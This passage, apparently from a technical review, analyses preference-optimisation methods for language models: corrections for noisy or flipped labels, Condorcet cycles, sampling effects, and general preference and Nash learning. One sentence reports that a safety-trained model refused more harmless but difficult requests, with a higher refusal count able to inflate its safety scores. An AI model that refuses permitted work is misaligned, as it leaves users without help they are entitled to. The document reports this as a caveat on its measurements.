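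*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses the same formula but estimates a separate reliability weight, 1 − ε, for each label. Its method, RW-DPO, uses a label at full strength when the weight is 1, ignores it at 0.5 and reverses it at 0. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by a large amount relative to the typical spread of score gaps in the dataset. In the paper's language-model experiments, the weight began to fall once the contradiction exceeded 0.85 times that spread. At twice the spread, the weight would settle at about 0.64. It could never go below 0.54, so the method could nearly ignore a label but not reverse it.

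Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any such method can detect flipped labels. Suppose a developer knows exactly how people would vote on a pair, sees one label and thinks it is equally likely to be flipped or not. The developer's chance of misjudging whether the label is flipped is then at least 1/(1 + e^gap), where "gap" is the size of the true score gap. This minimum is 30% for a 70% vote, 12% for an 88% vote and 1% for a 99% vote. To be nearly certain of finding every flip among 20,000 pairs with one label each, the developer would need every score gap to be about 10 or more, which means votes of at least 99.995%.

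Flip detection therefore works best where almost everyone agrees. If 99% of annotators prefer one answer and 10% of labels are flipped, about 92% of the labels for the unpopular answer are flips. In the 70 to 30 example, only 7 of 34 are, so treating them all as errors would dismiss about four real opinions for every mistake corrected.

RW-DPO could push A's probability towards 100% even when a 70 to 30 vote for A over B reflects a real difference of opinion. This happens if the weight of the labels for B falls below about 0.77 while the weight of the labels for A stays at 1, because the loss then has no finite optimum.

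### Limiting the influence of high losses

Dr. DPO, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces the influence of labels with high losses without identifying which labels are flipped. It uses distributionally robust optimisation, a family of methods that guard against errors in the data distribution. CompassDPO, which Liu and colleagues propose, limits high losses in each batch of training pairs in two steps.

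The first step begins after 30% of training. CompassDPO finds the labels in the batch that the model contradicts most and mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

(1 − w) × loss for the label + w × loss for the opposite label

Most labels have w = 0, and the batch average of w can't exceed 0.3. The second step lowers losses above the batch's 70th percentile part of the way to that level, which reduces the influence of those labels without discarding them. When Liu and colleagues tested each step alone, the second improved the model more than the first.

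A high loss means only that the model's prediction doesn't match the label. If 70 people choose A and 30 choose B, the labels for B have the higher losses as soon as the model gives A the higher probability, so both methods would tend to reduce the minority's influence even if nobody had made a mistake.

### Random flips on UltraFeedback

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues tested their method by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at β = 0.01 on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. They also tested PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, which blends the losses for a correct label, a flipped label and a tie according to the model's margin.

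The table shows how often a reward model preferred each model's answers to those of a model trained with DPO for two epochs on the original labels. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
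| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

rDPO recovered some of what DPO lost, whereas cDPO made the loss worse. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO beat DPO trained on the original labels at every flip rate. The apparent rise in RW-DPO's score at 30% is within the variation between runs.

However, these win rates don't show that either method found the wrong labels. RW-DPO reduced the weight of about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the others. Even when 30% of the labels were flipped, half of those it down-weighted were unflipped. According to a calculation from the final models, PLC-DPO was no more likely to correct flipped labels than unflipped ones, yet it did just as well. Some of the benefit must come from another effect of these losses on training, because RW-DPO already led DPO by 11 points (48.8% against 37.8%) after one epoch on the original labels, which had no added flips to correct.

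Luo and colleagues simulated detection in easier conditions, using a simple linear model that could represent the true preferences exactly. When only pairs with a true vote above about 97% had flipped labels, RW-DPO identified 95% of the flips, and 91% of the labels it marked down were flips. A language model's margins are much less reliable.

### Random flips in safety training

Liu and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which each label marks the safer of two responses. They trained Pythia-2.8B for one epoch at β = 0.1. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the trained model's response was safer than the dataset's preferred response, and a separate classifier counted unsafe responses.

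| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe, no flips | Unsafe, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 42.2% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

Flipping 30% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by 2.4 points, which was more than half of its gain over the untrained model's 40.2%.

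CompassDPO had the best results at every flip rate, and it makes the model safer with or without added flips. Its lead over DPO in win rate fell from 15.7 points without added flips to 13.3 points with 30% added flips, but its share of unsafe responses grew more slowly than DPO's.

A model can also score well on these measures by refusing more requests. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, CompassDPO refused more harmless but difficult requests than DPO, though fewer than Dr. DPO.

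### Flips that follow a rule

Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to the content of each pair. They used a random logistic model over features such as length to give each label a flip probability, and reversed the label if that probability was at least 80%. They adjusted the model to flip between 10% and 40% of the labels. When they trained FA-DPO on these labels, they gave its flip predictor only length as input, so it couldn't reproduce the rule exactly.

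The table compares DPO and FA-DPO at a flip rate of 40%. Ranking accuracy is the share of clean test pairs on which the implied reward favours the preferred answer. The win rate is measured against the model before preference training. HH_Golden is a dataset from Anthropic in which the chosen answers are much better than the rejected ones.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, FA-DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, FA-DPO |
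|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 98.8% | 26.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 78.5% | 35.4% | 59.0% |

These are large gains, but the test suits the method because one logistic model created the flips and another was used to find them. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO's accuracy with Pythia-1B was higher at 40% flips than at 10% (70.8% against 67.2%), perhaps because a rule that affects more pairs is easier to learn. Xu and colleagues also removed UltraFeedback pairs with similar scores before flipping labels. This left mostly clear choices, where a contradictory label is more likely to be a mistake.

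On real data, a flip predictor based on length could count a difference in taste as labelling error. If a minority prefers short answers, its labels could vary with length in a way that FA-DPO treats as error.

### Why the rankings of methods disagree

Luo and colleagues found that rDPO beat cDPO at every flip rate. But on UltraFeedback, Xu and colleagues found that cDPO's win rate was 9 to 11 points higher than rDPO's once they had flipped labels. On HH_Golden, rDPO had the higher win rate at three of the four flip rates.

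Training length explains part of the difference. At the start of training, the model gives every label a probability of one half, so DPO, cDPO and rDPO each treat all labels alike. Their updates differ only in overall size, and the optimisers commonly used for language models largely cancel such differences. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the three methods' average win rates across the flip rates were between 29.3% and 30.4% after one epoch. After two epochs, the averages were 36.8% for cDPO, 40.7% for DPO and 45.3% for rDPO.

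Methods that estimate individual label errors also need enough training to work. After one epoch, RW-DPO's win rate was 46.2% at a flip rate of 10% but only 31.6% at 30%. The method appeared immune to flips only in the second epoch, when the model's margins had become more informative. The first-epoch results alone would suggest that it slows the damage at low flip rates but doesn't prevent it.

Differences in tuning also make the studies harder to compare. Luo and colleagues gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate, which a developer wouldn't know. Liu and colleagues ran the other methods with the settings recommended in their original papers, but examined CompassDPO's settings on the same model and test set as the main results. CompassDPO's lead over Dr. DPO was only 2.5 points without flips, so better tuning of Dr. DPO might have reduced or removed it.

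Chance may also explain some of the reversals. In the UltraFeedback results from Xu and colleagues, DPO's win rate rose from 56.4% to 64.7% when the flip rate increased from 20% to 30%. The additional label errors are unlikely to have improved the model, so a difference of several points between two methods in that experiment may also be due to chance.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking within one study. After two epochs, Luo and colleagues' cDPO models had the highest average accuracy on clean test pairs (66.2%) but the lowest win rate. RW-DPO had a much higher win rate but an accuracy of only 63.0%. Its accuracy fell from 65.1% without flips to 61.2% at a flip rate of 30%, while its win rate stayed level. RW-DPO therefore looks worse to a developer who wants to recover the original preferences than to one who considers only the quality of the answers.

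### Minority labels in image models

In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. They count both mistakes and what they call valid but niche preferences as minority labels, and their method, Adaptive-DPO, reduces the weight of both.

To detect these labels, it compares several versions of the model saved at different points in training. For each pair it calculates two numbers:

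- c, how strongly the saved models contradict the label on average, from 0 to 1
- s, the variance of their margins on the pair

The minority score is u = s × c, and the label's weight is 1/(1 + k × u). With k = 10, a score of 0.1 halves the weight. The method also requires a larger margin on labels with a low score, but this improves the results only slightly.

Zhang and colleagues call c "intra-annotator confidence" and s "inter-annotator stability", but both numbers describe the model and use no information about annotators. Because the two are multiplied, if every saved model contradicts a label by the same amount, s is zero and the label keeps its full weight. The method can therefore miss steady contradictions, which the researchers describe as typical of obvious mistakes.

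Researchers flipped 20% of the labels in Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of 959,000 image comparisons, and found that the proportion of flipped labels rose with the minority score. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 at several flip rates and scored its images with ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. Before this training, its images scored −0.15.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
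|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

Adaptive-DPO trained with 30% of the labels flipped still scored higher than DPO trained on the original labels. On the larger SDXL model, with no added flips, DPO scored 0.87, rDPO 0.93 and Adaptive-DPO 0.95. Applying the same weighting to IPO on the smaller model raised IPO's score from 0.16 to 0.33.

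All these scores come from models that predict which images people generally like. A model that produced only the majority's favourite style would score well, even if it could no longer produce images that suit other tastes. The experiment with the original labels therefore can't show whether Adaptive-DPO removed labelling errors or minority tastes.

Zhang and colleagues showed 25 people two images for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". Eighteen preferred the left image and seven preferred the right, close to a 70 to 30 split, but the dataset's label favoured the right image. They present this pair as an example of subjective preference rather than error, yet their method is meant to reduce the weight of such a label just as it would for a misclick.

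Suppressing such a label may please more people, but it doesn't make the label wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that text data has less of this problem, because people judge text by simpler criteria such as length and accuracy. But *Diverging Preferences* counted the causes of disagreements about text and attributed most of them to taste or interpretation.

### Telling mistakes from dissent

Repeated labels from the same person can separate errors from opinions, whereas more labels from different people only make the vote share more precise. The table shows three populations that would each produce 66 labels for A and 34 for B in a single vote. If everyone judges the pair twice, and errors in the two judgements are independent, the results differ clearly between the populations.

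| What people prefer | Flip rate | A both times | B both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% A, 34% B | 0% | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| 70% A, 30% B | 10% | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 100% A | 34% | 44% | 12% | 45% |

A developer can estimate the flip rate ε from how often people repeat their choice. Under the same assumptions, the chance of choosing the same answer twice is (1 − ε)² + ε². The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would imply a flip rate of 20%, but only if none of the changed answers came from indifference.

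Asking a rater to label the same pair twice can't reveal a mistake the rater makes consistently. A rater who misunderstands the instructions or believes a false claim may give the same wrong label both times. To find these mistakes, the developer has to ask the rater for a reason or check the facts.

Annotator identities help distinguish random errors from real preferences by linking each person's labels across pairs. Suppose someone judges 20 pairs, each with a short and a long answer, and chooses the short one 18 times while most people choose the long one. If everyone preferred long answers and flipped 34% of their labels at random, the chance that this person would choose the short answer at least 18 times would be less than one in a million. A preference for short answers is a much better explanation, although a misread instruction could produce the same pattern.

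Annotator identities can also make matters worse if the developer uses them only to score reliability. Luo and colleagues mention Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that gives each annotator one reliability weight. Under their formula, a weight below one half reverses a person's labels. Someone who consistently prefers the minority's answer could get such a weight, and training would then count their votes as votes for the majority's answer. To prevent this, the developer has to estimate both what each person prefers and how often they make mistakes, which requires several labels from each person on related questions.

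## Preferences that run in a circle

A set of majority votes can contradict itself even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three people rank the same three answers:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever answer the developer picks, two of the three voters agree on another they would prefer. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the 18th-century French mathematician who described it.

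### Why the margins cancel

Let g(y) be log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], the amount by which training has raised an answer's log-probability. The margin of A over B is then g(A) − g(B), and the margins around the cycle add up to

h(A, B) + h(B, C) + h(C, A) = [g(A) − g(B)] + [g(B) − g(C)] + [g(C) − g(A)] = 0

Each g appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero for every language model and every loss. No model can match all three votes, because that would require three positive margins, and their sum would be positive.

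Now suppose every majority in the cycle has the same share p and the developer has equally many labels for each pair. The average DPO loss is the mean of

f(z) = −p × log σ(z) − (1 − p) × log σ(−z)

at three values of z, which are β times the three margins. The function f is convex (it curves upwards), so its mean at three points is at least as large as its value at the mean of those points. The mean of the three margins is zero, so the loss can't fall below f(0), which is log 2, or 0.693, whatever the value of p. It equals 0.693 only when all three margins are zero. The best DPO can do with an even cycle is therefore to leave the three answers exactly as the reference model had them. IPO has the same optimum, because its squared loss is also convex.

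This is true even when the labels for each pair in the cycle are unanimous. A single label for A over B would normally push DPO's margin towards infinity, but if the developer adds one label for B over C and one for C over A, the optimal margin drops to zero.

The loss would also stay at 0.693 if people were evenly split on every pair. A developer can tell the two cases apart only by checking the vote shares for each pair.

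The cancellation is exact only if the developer has the same number of labels for each pair. Suppose each majority is two thirds, but the pair A and B has ten times as many labels as each of the other pairs. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives all three responses equal probability, DPO gives A 95%, C 5% and B 0.3%. People's preferences still have no winner, and A comes first only because the developer collected more labels for the pair that A wins.

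### An uneven cycle

Most cycles will have majorities of different sizes. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. With equally many labels per pair and an even reference model, the results are:

| Answer | Average win rate | IPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 67% | 48% | 98.5% |
| C | 50% | 24% | 31% | 1.5% |
| B | 40% | 9% | 21% | 0.02% |

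A's win rate is (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6, counting its comparison with itself as half a win. Under IPO, A leads C by a margin of 1 nat, and C leads B by the same margin.

Both losses rank the answers A, C, B, although most people prefer B to C and most prefer C to A. This order goes against two majorities, while A, B, C would go against only one, the fewest possible in a cycle of three answers. Both losses follow the Borda count here, and A's large majority over B raises A's count and lowers B's enough to outweigh the two narrow majorities.

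DPO fits the votes badly. Its scores imply that 70% of people prefer A to B, 40% prefer B to C and 40% prefer C to A. Its average loss falls from 0.693 to only 0.652, whereas a model that fit each pair separately would reach 0.557.

### When IPO misses a majority winner

The number of labels for each pair depends on how the developer samples answers. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, published in February 2026, Chen and colleagues examine how sampling affects IPO, with and without cycles. They assume that the developer has unlimited labels and draws both answers in a pair independently from the same distribution.

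A natural test is whether the model favours a majority winner, an answer that beats every other answer in a direct vote. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution ensures this for all preferences. In their counterexample for equal sampling of three answers, A beats B and C with roughly 58% each, and B beats C with roughly 92%. A is the majority winner and there is no cycle. But B has an average win rate of 61% and A has 55%, so IPO at β = 0.1 gives B a probability of 62% and A 34%.

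A developer who knew the preferences could choose a sampling distribution that puts the majority winner first. If nearly all sampled answers are the winner itself, its average win rate is close to one half, because it mostly ties with itself, and every other answer has a lower one. In the example, A comes first once C makes up less than about 19% of the sample. Similarly, if A, B and C form a cycle and each beats D, some sampling distribution makes all three more probable than D.

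But the developer has to know which answer wins before deciding what to compare. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences as the comparisons come in, but leave the method to future work. Reproducing a whole ranking is harder still. They show that for some perfectly ordered preferences, IPO can place the best answer anywhere except last, depending on the sampling, and that for others no sampling distribution gives the right order.

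IPO preserves the preference order under any sampling distribution if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that an answer's majority over a much worse answer is at least as large as its majority over a slightly worse one. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model always have this property. DPO's optimum is the same for every sampling distribution if and only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

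### Sampling mostly good answers

Even when sampling can't change the order of the answers, it can change how much probability the top answer gets. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 95% prefer A to a poor answer C, and 93% prefer B to C. A's win rate is 10 points higher than B's when the opponent is A or B, but only 2 points higher when the opponent is C, because both almost always beat C.

If 80% of the sampled answers are C, IPO at β = 0.1 gives A a margin of 0.36 nats over B. If C makes up 10% and the rest are split equally between A and B, the margin is 0.92 nats. A's odds over B rise from 1.4 to 2.5, with the same preferences in both cases.

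Chen and colleagues prove this for strongly transitive preferences in which a better answer's advantage lies mainly in comparisons with other good answers. They argue that such preferences are common, because a prompt has a few good answers and many poor ones. Sampling good answers more often helps the model tell them apart, but it also reduces variety.

The result for DPO is weaker because it covers only small changes in sampling and a weighted average of the score gaps. In the example with A, B and C, the vote shares fit the Bradley–Terry model almost exactly, so DPO's optimum would barely move.

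### Repeated rounds on a cycle

When developers repeat the training in rounds, the latest model often writes the answers for the next comparisons. Chen and colleagues describe such a loop with two numbers between 0 and 1:

- λ is the share of sampled answers that come from the latest model. The rest come from a fixed source.
- α is how closely the reference model follows the latest model. At α = 0 the reference model never changes, and at α = 1 each round starts from the previous round's result.

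On an even cycle, the balanced model that gives each answer one third is a fixed point, meaning that training leaves it unchanged. The question is whether a model that starts slightly off balance returns to it. Let d be each majority's lead over 50%, so d = 0.2 for a majority of 70%. In terms of the KL weight β (Chen and colleagues use β for its inverse), an IPO model moves away from the balanced point if

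α² + d² × λ² / (3β²) > 1

and it then keeps oscillating. At α = 1 this is true of every cycle, as long as the latest model supplies any of the answers. At α = 0, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, it is true if the majorities are above about 67%.

An example shows why. Suppose each majority is 70%, the reference model is fixed and even, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, and the first model gives A 40% and B and C 30% each. A is the most common opponent, and C beats A, so after one round C leads with 40%. This helps B, which beats C, and after three rounds B leads with 41%. After four rounds A leads again with 45%. The swings grow for a while. After 12 rounds A has 57%, and one round later C has 59%. A developer who stopped after either round would release a model with a clear favourite, although the votes are balanced.

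Mixing in fixed data can prevent this. Another theorem in the paper shows that the loop in this example converges from any starting model if half of the sampled answers come from a fixed, uniform distribution. A larger β or a smaller α also helps.

DPO is less stable. The corresponding condition is

α² + 16 × d² × λ² / (3β²) > 1

The factor of 16 arises because DPO's margin is about four times IPO's for close votes. With the same settings as before, DPO starts to oscillate once the majorities exceed about 54%. Even if only half of the answers come from the latest model, majorities of 59% are enough to make it oscillate.

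### Repeated rounds on ordered preferences

When preferences have a consistent order, the loop can instead end with the model giving all of the probability to the best answer. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens for both IPO and DPO at α = 1, where each round adds to the previous round's margins.

A smaller α limits the build-up. If the loop settles, the next model equals the current one, so the IPO update becomes

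log π = α × log π + (1 − α) × log π_ref + win rates/β + a constant

Moving the first term to the left side and dividing by 1 − α shows that the final model is the same as if the KL weight had been β × (1 − α) and the reference model had never changed. When the vote is 70 to 30 for A over B and β = 0.1, IPO produces a margin of 2 nats after one round, which gives A 88%. With repeated rounds at α = 0.5, the margin reaches 4 nats and A gets 98%. At α = 0.9, it reaches 20 nats and B's share is close to zero.

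Chen and colleagues conclude that a more diverse reference model or data source can't fundamentally prevent this concentration. That is right for α = 1, but for smaller values, the original reference model's odds still multiply the final odds in full. At α = 0.5, a lean towards B of more than 4 nats would survive repeated rounds.

### The HelpSteer simulations

To check the theory on more realistic preferences, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset of 35,331 responses. Each response has separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers took 7,497 prompts and chose four responses to each at random. For each of the six possible pairs, they drew one of the five qualities at random and set the vote share to

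σ(first response's score − second response's score)

A one-point lead therefore gives 73% of the vote. Cycles can arise because labellers judge different pairs on different qualities. One response may beat a second on correctness but lose to a third on verbosity, while the second beats the third on some other quality.

This produced 118 sets of preferences with a cycle and 4,924 that were strongly transitive. The researchers left out the remaining 2,455, which had no cycle but weren't strongly transitive. They then applied the update formula 3,000 times to each set they kept.

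On the cyclic sets, the average oscillation size grew as α or λ/β increased, though it varied widely between sets. On the ordered sets, the final model became more concentrated, and with strong settings it gave one response almost all of the probability. DPO behaved similarly, but α had little effect on its oscillations. The patterns persisted when the researchers replaced the exact vote shares in two example sets with the results of five simulated votes per pair.

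Chen and colleagues warn that taking more answers from the latest model pushes it towards collapse. Contrary to the theory, a larger λ made the final model slightly less concentrated on average across all ordered sets.

These simulations use a formula with four probabilities and don't involve a language model. Real training stops before the optimum in each round, which would make each step smaller. The cycles also come from randomly drawn qualities, so the simulations show what happens if people judge different pairs by different standards, but not that people do so.

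### How often cycles occur

Only 118 of the 7,497 HelpSteer sets, or 1.6%, contained a cycle. This figure says little about people, because nobody compared the responses directly.

Much human preference data can't show how common circular preferences are, because it has only one pair of responses per prompt. Researchers who design methods for such preferences often cite a 1969 study of circular choices by the psychologist Amos Tversky. The study is evidence that people can have circular preferences, but it doesn't measure how common they are in labels for language models.

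If three voters rank three answers at random, their majority preferences form a cycle 5.6% of the time. The chance of at least one cycle grows quickly with the number of answers, because any group of three can form one. With 30 answers, it is more than 43%. Cycles are rarer among real voters, who agree with each other more than random ones do.

Mistakes can also create cycles. The small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would imply that people flip 20% of their labels. At that rate, someone with a firm ranking of three answers would produce a cycle 16% of the time, compared with 25% for someone choosing at random. More raters would remove these cycles, because the majority on each pair would match the true order. But adding more people like the three consistent voters would not remove the cycle among them.

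Cycles are easier to count in model-made labels, because a model can compare every pair of responses. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, asked several models to compare ten responses per problem. When GPT-4o was the judge, cycles appeared in 64% of the comparison sets for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in 38% of those for MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

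GPT-4o could have produced this many cycles while making few mistakes. Ten responses form 45 pairs. If a judge otherwise follows one ranking, reversing one of the 9 pairs of neighbours creates no cycle, but reversing any one of the other 36 pairs does. Random mistakes in about 3% of comparisons would therefore put a cycle in 64% of the sets. Many of the ten responses may also have been equally good, leaving the judge little basis for choosing. A program either works or fails, so these cycles are more likely to come from an unreliable judge than from differences in taste.

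### Removing cycles

Hu and colleagues treat cycles as noise and remove them. Their method, GED, adds up the votes of several judge models and draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair of responses, weighted by the size of the lead. It then looks for the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves no cycle, using an approximation because an exact search can take too long. GED then ranks each response by how many others can be reached from it along the remaining arrows.

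In the main test, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote ten responses to each question, and the judges picked one. The table shows the average score of the chosen responses on five benchmarks.

| Judge | With cycles | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| The three smaller judges combined | 54.9 | 56.1 |

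Removing cycles helped every judge, by 0.9 to 2.0 points. Four of the five benchmarks have correct answers, so a true order exists, at least between right and wrong responses. The method's theoretical guarantee depends on such an order, because it assumes one true set of preferences without cycles. It also assumes that judges reverse each of these preferences independently and less than half of the time.

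Hu and colleagues also used GED to choose the best of eight responses to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the chosen responses. A reward model scored the trained models on Anthropic's dialogues. The Llama 2 model scored 67.2 when trained on GED's choices, 66.7 when trained on the longest responses and 66.1 when trained on random ones. The Mistral model scored 63.5, 62.5 and 61.3, in the same order. The comparison doesn't include GED without the removal step, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing cycles. It also isn't direct evidence about DPO, because the models trained on single responses instead of pairs.

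When a cycle reflects what people want, deleting part of it can badly distort the result. In the three-voter example, with an even reference model and β = 0.1, DPO trained on all the votes gives each answer a third of the probability. If the developer deletes the votes between C and A to break the cycle, the remaining votes fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and A gets 99.9%. Deleting the votes between A and B would give B 99.9% instead. All three majorities are the same size, so nothing in the data justifies one deletion over another.

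Large-scale filtering may break cycles even if it isn't designed to detect them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. Part of the filtering kept only labels that agreed with both a reward model trained on human-verified data and at least one other automatic check. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't agree with every label in a cycle, so at least one label would fail this test.

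The filtering improved the reward models. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model, whereas adding filtered pairs steadily raised the score. Liu and colleagues then reversed the labels on the discarded pairs and added them back, which raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

But in a smaller test, filtering by language models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The annotators followed detailed guidelines and used search engines to check facts, so much of the benefit probably came from correcting errors. The study didn't measure the effect of removing cycles, and a benchmark with one accepted answer per question can't show whether filtering also removed legitimate disagreement.

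### More than one score per answer

A developer who wants to keep the cycles needs a preference model that can represent them. One option is a model that reads both answers together and predicts the vote. It can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing every pair of ten answers takes 45 predictions, and the result may depend on which answer comes first.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, instead give each answer several numbers. In the simplest version of their General Preference Model (GPM), an answer has two numbers, x and y, and the predicted log-odds that people prefer A to B are

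x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

If the two numbers are coordinates, each answer is an arrow from the origin. The formula is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B, so A beats B when that angle is less than half a turn. If A, B and C have equal lengths and are spaced anticlockwise a third of a turn apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To match the three voters' two-thirds majorities exactly, each arrow must be about 0.89 long.

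The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which y is the same for every answer, because the formula then reduces to a difference of scores. GPM can represent more complicated patterns by using more pairs of numbers per answer, and Zhang and colleagues prove that k pairs per answer are enough to represent any preferences among k answers. The language model processes each answer only once, so comparing ten answers takes ten runs instead of one for each of the 45 pairs of answers.

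The GPM paper reports nearly perfect accuracy on a test set of cycles, where a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. The Bradley–Terry result is expected mathematically, since a single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right and an even cycle favours no order. The paper also reports consistent gains on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Language models trained with GPM's preferences outperformed those trained with a Bradley–Terry model in tests such as AlpacaEval 2.

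### Separating the order from the cycle

Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and a fourth answer, D, beats all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that GPM can't represent this with two numbers per answer. D beats only answers less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and three answers within the same half circle can't form a cycle. Using more numbers per answer solves the problem for this cycle, but Huang and colleagues prove that however many are used, the problem returns for some cycle.

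Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary score to GPM's numbers:

log-odds of A over B = [r(A) − r(B)] + circular part

D can now have a high score whatever the cycle looks like. Any set of preferences splits into these two parts, and the uneven cycle shows how:

| Pair | Log-odds of the vote | Difference in scores | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B (90%) | 2.20 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
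| B over C (60%) | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| C over A (60%) | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |

The scores put the answers in the order A, C, B, as DPO and IPO do. The circular part holds what those losses can't fit, including the majority preference for B over C.

HRC uses only one more number per answer than GPM, so it takes almost the same compute to run. Huang and colleagues report that it beat both the Bradley–Terry model and GPM on RewardBench 2, but the gain they highlight, for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, is only 1.23%. They emphasise its results on questions with several equally good answers. But a tie differs from a cycle, because a single score can represent a tie by giving both answers the same value.

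The clearest evidence for both models comes from tests on cycles that the researchers built themselves. These tests confirm that a model can learn a cycle when the data contains one. Huang and colleagues also found that HRC learned mixtures of order and cycles faster and more accurately than GPM. But the tests don't measure how much the models would help on human labels. If cycles in those labels are rare or mostly due to mistakes, a model that can represent them may only fit the noise better.

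### Nash learning

A better preference model still leaves open which answers the language model should give. Nash learning from human feedback treats this as a game. It looks for a model whose answers win at least half of the comparisons against those of any rival model:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

IPO, by contrast, maximises wins against a fixed set of opponents. Huang et al. credit Munos et al. with bringing the game to language-model training and list Swamy et al. among those who developed it further.

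On the even cycle, the solution gives each answer a third of the time. A model that favoured A would lose to one that favoured C. On the uneven cycle, the solution without a KL penalty is very different from IPO's.

| Answer | IPO, β = 0.1 | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 17% |
| B | 9% | 17% |
| C | 24% | 67% |

The Nash solution gives C the most probability because only B beats C, and A beats B so heavily that a model that often answered B would be easy to defeat. The Nash solution wins exactly half of its comparisons against A, B or C. IPO's model wins only 44% of its comparisons against a model that always answers C.

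A developer could defend either result. IPO favours A, which wins more often against an answer chosen at random. On average, no alternative would win a majority against the Nash solution. Oddly, though, if the proportion of people who prefer A to B rose from 90% to 100%, C's share of the Nash solution would rise to 71%, even though nobody had changed their mind about C.

According to Chen and colleagues, a 2025 paper on Condorcet cycles by Liu, Long and colleagues proved that Nash learning without a KL penalty gives all of the probability to the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside the group. When there is a majority winner, it is the only answer in that group. In the example where IPO preferred B to the majority winner, A, Nash learning without the penalty would therefore always answer A.

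That property is bad for minority views. The model that can't be beaten gives A every time, whether A wins the vote 70 to 30 or 51 to 49. Nash learning preserves several views only when the majorities form a cycle or tie. A KL penalty would soften this effect, but it would also reintroduce the reference model's bias.

The method takes more computation than DPO because the opponent changes as the model improves, so each round needs new answers and new judgements. The judgements usually come from a preference model, and errors in that model affect the result. Training can also circle around the solution without reaching it. Chen and colleagues note that updates like those in their loop aren't generally expected to settle in such games, even though their average may be balanced.

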